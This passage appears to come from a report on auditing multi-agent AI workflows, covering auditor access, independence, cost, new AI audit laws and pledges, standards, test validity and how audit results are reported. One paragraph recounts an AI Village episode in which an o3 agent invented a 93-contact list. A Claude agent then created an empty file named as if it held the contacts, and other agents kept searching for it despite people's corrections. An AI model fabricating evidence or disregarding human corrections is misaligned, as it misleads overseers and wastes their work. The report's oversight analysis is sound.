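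Matching fingerprints show that the same text left one company and reached the next, without revealing it to anyone else. They don't show what either company did with the text internally, so the auditor still needs the researcher's tool calls to learn which filing it opened. The third step is probably the hardest, because a small buyer may have no power to demand audit rights from a large supplier, and the supplier may use subcontractors of its own. The shortest retention period limits the whole audit. If the buyer keeps records for a year but the data company deletes them after 30 days, the trace for a complaint made two months later will have a gap in the middle.

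No published audit seems to cover a workflow with agents from several companies, so it is unclear how well these steps would work in practice. For each missing record, auditors should at least name the company and say whether it refused to share the record or no longer had it, because the two cases call for different responses.

### Security and personal data

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that sharing sensitive material with auditors could lead to the leak, theft or sabotage of trade secrets or assets that matter for national security. A company that only operates a workflow has less to lose because it usually doesn't hold the model's weights, but its traces may contain customers' names, prices and confidential contracts.

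But a company that decides alone what to withhold can also hide its mistakes. Redacted records are a compromise if the auditor can check the redactions, for example by comparing a random sample of the redacted traces with the originals at the company's offices. If the redaction has removed important evidence from 5% of the traces, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

In a secure on-site review, auditors read the originals but can't take copies away. This protects the material better than sending it out, but makes the findings harder for anyone else to verify. The company should therefore keep a sealed copy of everything the auditors read, and the auditors should keep a cryptographic hash of that copy. If somebody disputes the result, a second auditor can use the hash to check that the copy is unchanged, then examine the same evidence.

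### Cost

METR estimates that its analysis used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, excluding the investigators' time. An ordinary workflow has much shorter traces, so its audit should cost far less, but smaller companies may still struggle to pay for one. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised the concern that audits are expensive and the industry is still developing, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the state's bill on AI auditors.

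An auditor can save money by starting with the least access that could answer the question. If the report and the filing already prove that the supplier workflow broke the rule, the company may need a full trace of that run but not a review of every prompt and program. After a serious incident, an auditor can also do a short investigation to establish the basic facts before a longer one to find the causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this one, including its origins in training, could take weeks or months.

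### Can an auditor be independent of the company that grants access?

Payment is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence, since an auditor who needs the next contract may hesitate to report a serious fault. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free model access, but its report acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, but auditors would still face it even if they all disclosed it.

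Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company, can ask for records before the company deletes them and notice when a dataset is incomplete. METR's return visits show the value of this access, because the investigators received most of their transcripts only on the third visit. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and the company can still end the arrangement. A fixed term and an irrevocable right to publish would help.

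An investigator with legal powers would depend less on companies' goodwill. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand records and publishes its own findings. But companies may volunteer less information if they expect an investigator to use everything they say against them.

### What laws and pledges provide

Several governments and companies made new commitments on outside audits in 2026, but most cover only the developers of large models. None of the measures below requires an ordinary company that builds a workflow on somebody else's model to have the workflow audited.

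Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers. The yearly audits begin in 2028 and test whether a developer has followed the act's rules on managing catastrophic risks. Auditors must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

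The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, allows the developer to impose security rules on the auditor, such as restricting note-taking or requiring materials to be read on site. It also prohibits financial ties between the developer and auditor and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The audit duty in this version applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

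The audit could include a developer's own agents, because the developer's rules must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it would give an auditor no reason to examine an outdated revenue figure. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, although developers must keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

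Two California laws of September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer or operator has to use one, and Senator McNerney's office also calls the framework voluntary. If an operator who used such an organization is sued, the court can consider the audit, which may help the operator but doesn't decide the case.

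From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a state register to sell audits of the controls an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, or take on work if a financial or other relationship would impair their objectivity. An earlier version would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final version doesn't include that ban. Both laws cover systems as well as models, so a multi-agent workflow could qualify, but only if its owner commissions an audit or another law requires one.

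The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents from a model's provider. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts for this and request technical access, including to source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

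These powers apply to models, but Article 75 extends the Commission's supervision to systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Commission could therefore supervise Anthropic's Research feature, which runs on Anthropic's own models. It would not supervise an insurer's workflow on the same models under this article, although other parts of the act may apply if the insurer uses the workflow for a high-risk purpose.

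**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should also prevent models from gaining unintended access to other computer systems, which makes them relevant to a developer's own agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so two companies could both keep the pledge while giving their auditors very different access.

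Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments cover the two developers, not the customers who build workflows on their models. Customers who want an outside audit of their workflow have to negotiate access to any records the developer holds.

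## Against which standards can a multi-agent system be judged?

An auditor can judge a multi-agent system against its owner's written requirements, the laws that apply to its use, and several voluntary frameworks. But no widely used standard seems to set a maximum failure rate for such systems, so the company that owns the workflow or its customers usually have to set one.

People use the word "standard" for three different things:

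| What the standard covers | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's management | Does the company have a sound process for running its AI systems? | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The system's properties | Does this workflow do what it should? | ISO/IEC 25059, or a buyer's rule that figures must come from 2026 filings |
| The audit method | Did the auditor collect and weigh the evidence properly? | ISO's guidelines for auditing management systems |

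ISO/IEC 25059 names qualities an AI system should have, such as robustness and transparency, but sets no minimum score for them. A company that uses it still has to decide what robustness means for its own workflow and how much is enough.

### Why a certified company can have an unreliable workflow

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can hire a certifier to confirm that it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects problems.

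Suppose the company behind the supplier report has this certificate, along with a written risk assessment, a manager responsible for the workflow, a file of test results and a complaints procedure. Its planner agent can still send the rule about 2026 filings to only one other agent. The certifier checks whether the company has a process for testing its workflows, but not whether the $48 million comes from the right filing. The company sets many of its own objectives, so two certified companies may accept very different error rates.

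The certificate still has some value to an auditor, because a certified company is more likely to have kept its logs and to know who changed an agent's instructions. Good test results don't prove good management either. A workflow can pass every test this month and fail next month because a developer changed a prompt and nobody checked the effect.

### What the Australian reports ask companies to test

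The closest thing to a standard for interacting agents may be two reports that the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote for the Australian government. The 2025 report describes testing techniques, and the 2026 report lists failures and the controls for them. Neither has legal force, and the 2026 report makes no policy recommendations. Both review existing research instead of testing the controls in new experiments.

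In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort systems by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or no common governing body. When one organisation governs all the agents, the main requirement is to test them together in the configuration it will use. The organisation should start in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and add more as it gains confidence in its controls. It should also inject faults, as Paduraru and colleagues recommend, for example by making two tools return contradictory results.

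Reid and colleagues describe a failure that a test of single agents would miss. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a name suggesting it held the contacts. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin, so that agents can tell an invented file from a verified one. They also note that using models from different companies didn't prevent this failure.

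Another test is to change an agent's permissions mid-run. For example, a company might authorise its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then notice the mistake and lower the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. If the agent checked its authority only at the start, it could agree to a price above the new limit. A test with a fixed limit wouldn't reveal this failure.

The people who supervise the agents need testing too. A company can insert known errors into the requests that reviewers are asked to approve and count how many they catch. It can also give reviewers a finished run and ask them to reconstruct what happened and where somebody could have intervened. For errors taken from past runs, Reid and colleagues suggest first having people examine the cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their findings with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.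 This usefully adds to the research on LLM judges, because human review can also be in place without catching errors.

When several organisations share a system, none of them can test all of it alone. The report recommends joint tests in a shared environment, and simulated partners if the real ones are unavailable or unknown. Simulations are weaker evidence because they depend on an organisation's assumptions about agents it can't inspect. For agents that deal with strangers on the open web, testers should play the part of a hostile counterparty.

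*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, condenses this into advice for businesses. It recommends evaluating interacting agents as a system, and agreeing on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before agents from different organisations interact. The centre plans further guidance on agents.

### How much to trust a test, and what remains a judgement

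The 2025 report concentrates on validity, which is whether a test measures what it should and supports the decision that a company bases on it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five types. For the supplier workflow, they would lead to questions like these:

- **Content:** Do the tests include amended filings, missing filings and suppliers with several years of accounts?
- **Criterion:** Do versions with better test scores also make fewer mistakes in real reports?
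- **Construct:** Does counting the messages that contain a date show whether the dates are right?
- **External:** Would the workflow do as well with long, untidy filings as with the short ones in the test?
- **Consequential:** What happens if the test misses an error and a buyer relies on the report?

An invalid test can lead a company to believe that agents don't misread one another, but it doesn't cause the misreading. *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page introducing the report, misstates the report's argument when it says that the failures themselves result from a lack of validity.

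No single test is valid in every respect, so the report recommends four stages: simplified simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. If the results of two stages disagree, the company should find out why before it continues. Even a successful pilot can mislead, because the extra human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear when supervision is reduced.

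Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor n to allow for the difference between a simulation and real use. A rate of 2% and a factor of 3 would give an expected rate of 6%. The company has to choose n itself, with a larger value for a less realistic simulation. If no run fails, the result is zero whatever the factor, so it would be safer to multiply the upper confidence limit. After 299 clean runs, that limit is about 1%, so a factor of 3 gives 3%.

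The reports leave the most important decisions to the company. The 2025 report covers which failures could happen and how to measure them, but not how severe they would be or whether the company should accept them. The 2026 report tells companies to limit how many approvals a reviewer handles, but gives no number. It also acknowledges that it can be difficult to decide where a multi-agent system begins and ends, and calls for new standards for evaluating these systems.

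### Which other standards exist, and are they binding?

| Standard or law | Legal force | Does it address links between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Voluntary | Not specifically |
| AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents | Voluntary, with certification | Yes, through a required log of the chain of actions |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Yes, including the movement of data between agents |
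| OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications | Voluntary | Yes, two of the ten risks concern them |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | None, since it launched as a programme of work | Yes, through planned work on protocols and identity |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 | Not by name |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Reid and colleagues cite it for taint tracing, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label through every handoff. In the supplier workflow, the $48 million figure would have kept its label for the 2024 filing even after the writer agent dropped the date from its sentence.

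OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures in its list of ten risks. Most of the list concerns attacks, so a company could address all ten risks and still publish a figure from the wrong year. Some weaknesses can lead to both attacks and honest mistakes. For example, two companies may use the same message format but mean different things by a field called "deadline" or "authorised". Reid and colleagues note that OWASP treats this mismatch as something an attacker could exploit.

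The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its programme in February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), its three aims are to support industry-led standards, support open-source protocols for agents, and research agents' security and identity. Comments on agents' security were due in March, and comments on a paper about their identity were due in April. The initiative contained no requirements at its launch, so an auditor couldn't have tested a workflow against it. But the law firm Pillsbury expects that the resulting standards may influence procurement requirements and financial supervision, and a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid once a large customer puts it in a contract.

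The EU AI Act is the only law in the table. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the companies that provide and use it generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's output, disregard it and stop the system. These requirements apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding whether a person is creditworthy. They probably wouldn't cover the supplier report, which concerns a company's finances, not a person's.

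The act has no specific rules on handoffs. If a message between two agents explains why a workflow rejected somebody's loan, a log without that message would probably not serve the purpose of Article 12, but regulators and courts have yet to settle such questions. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of errors a human supervisor has to catch. The Australian test with planted errors could measure the share a supervisor does catch, but a company would still have to decide whether it was high enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't settle either question.

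### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked together

Research papers use the same few words for success, but count different things:

| Measure | What researchers count | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Tasks finished correctly | 90% of permitted tasks with ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) | Rules broken along the way |
| Contract compliance | Rules kept | 97.3% average compliance with hard rules (Bhardwaj) | Anything the contract doesn't mention |
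| Groundedness | Claims with support | 58.7% of AI-Q's claims that needed a citation (Hirsch and colleagues) | Whether the source is right |
| Attribution accuracy | Failed runs for which a method finds the labelled step | 39.3% of long runs (Zheng and colleagues) | How often the workflow fails |
| Interaction failures | Runs that break a system-wide requirement | 47 of 60 runs (Ma and colleagues) | Failures that the test wasn't looking for |

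Attribution accuracy measures the tool used to investigate failures, not the workflow itself, so a very reliable workflow could still have failures that are almost impossible to trace.

Even two scores for the same quality may not be comparable. Paduraru and colleagues define one rate for all unsupported claims and another for only those that later steps rely on. If two of a report's ten claims lack support and one of those two leads an agent to place an order, the rates are 20% and 10%. Huang and colleagues instead counted the runs with at least one error.

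Imagine two workflows that write financial reports. Workflow A makes 10 claims per report, and 4% of them are unsupported. Workflow B makes 40 claims per report, and 2% are unsupported. If the errors are independent, the share of reports with at least one unsupported claim is:

- Workflow A: 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%
- Workflow B: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

B does better if a study counts wrong claims, but A does better if it counts reports that contain an error. Suppose one paper gives the share of A's reports that contain an error, 34%, and another gives the share of B's claims that are wrong, 2%. Both figures are correct, but B appears to be 17 times as reliable even though more of its reports contain an error. A is the better choice for a buyer who wants short reports that are completely right, while a buyer who checks each claim anyway may prefer B.

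Workflows are also hard to compare when their tasks, models and judges differ, so a company has to give both workflows the same tasks and score them in the same way. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing a workflow with a single agent, a human team and its own past results. A workflow that fails on 5% of reports may be worth keeping if people make the same mistakes in 8%, but worth replacing if a single agent makes them in 2%.

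### What a comparable audit report has to state

Two auditors could examine the same workflow and reach different results because one looked at failed runs from March and the other at a random sample from September. Readers can recognise such differences only if each audit report gives eight pieces of information. The entries below come from an invented audit of the supplier workflow.

| Item | Example entry |
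|---|---|
| Scope | All four agents and the links between them, for reports written in September 2026 |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and contract rules of each agent, with no changes during the month |
| Access | Full traces and the filings, but no working copy of the system |
| Criteria | Every figure comes from a 2026 filing, and no handoff changes its meaning |
| Number of runs | 300, which the auditor drew at random from a complete list of 2,000; 12 broke the rule about filings |
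| Judge validation | Code checked the years. An LLM judge looked for changes in meaning, after finding 33 of 40 known errors and wrongly flagging 4 of 40 sound handoffs in a test |
| Unresolved cases | 5 runs in which the filing or part of the trace was missing |
| Severity | 3 of the 12 errors changed a figure by more than 10%, which the buyer had defined as serious |

Although only five cases are unresolved, they noticeably affect the failure rate in the sample. If none of them broke the rule about filings, the rate is 12 / 300 = 4.0%. If all five did, it is 17 / 300 = 5.7%. The report should give both figures, because a company could otherwise lower its reported failure rate by losing the records of its worst runs. The confidence interval for all 2,000 runs adds sampling uncertainty to this range.

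Auditors need to repeat the runs and recheck the judge when a prompt, tool or model changes. Readers can use the versions of these components and the date of the judge's test to see whether the results still apply.

Severity is the hardest item to compare. One auditor may call an outdated revenue figure minor because the buyer noticed it, while another calls it serious because the buyer could have missed it. Auditors can reduce such differences by writing down their severity scale before reading any runs. They can also describe the actual effect of each serious error, so that readers can apply a different scale.

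### Should every workflow have to meet the same threshold?

A common threshold would help customers who can't judge a test. A small firm that buys a research workflow probably doesn't know whether it is normal for 4% of reports to contain an old figure, and has little power to negotiate. A common threshold would also stop a company from running the tests first and then choosing a limit it has already met. The case for a common threshold is stronger when agents from several companies work together, since each company depends on the others' reliability. Reid and colleagues compare this with international flights, which are routine because countries follow a shared framework.

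The same failure rate can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 runs produce about ten failures. If the workflow writes product descriptions and each mistake costs $20 to fix, the total is $200. If it approves payments and each mistake loses $50,000, the total is $500,000. A single limit for both would be either dangerously loose for the payments or so strict that the product descriptions become needlessly expensive to test. Companies would also have to be tested on the same tasks, or they could pass by choosing easy ones.

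Setting thresholds according to how a system is used seems better justified, provided that the company sets them before testing and lets the people who would bear the losses see them. The definitions, scoring and report contents can still be the same for everyone. A few requirements, such as a complete trace and enforced limits on what each agent may do, could also apply to every workflow that affects outsiders.

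Both approaches assume that the company knows what its agents will do. Conventional risk assessment starts with a list of activities, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose agent. According to Reid and colleagues, many such systems never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe, and companies often respond by restricting the agent to a narrow task. Their report mentions two alternatives. People could approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or the agent could earn wider permissions gradually, like an apprentice. Unlike an apprentice, though, an agent can't be held accountable for a mistake, so a person still has to take responsibility for each new permission.
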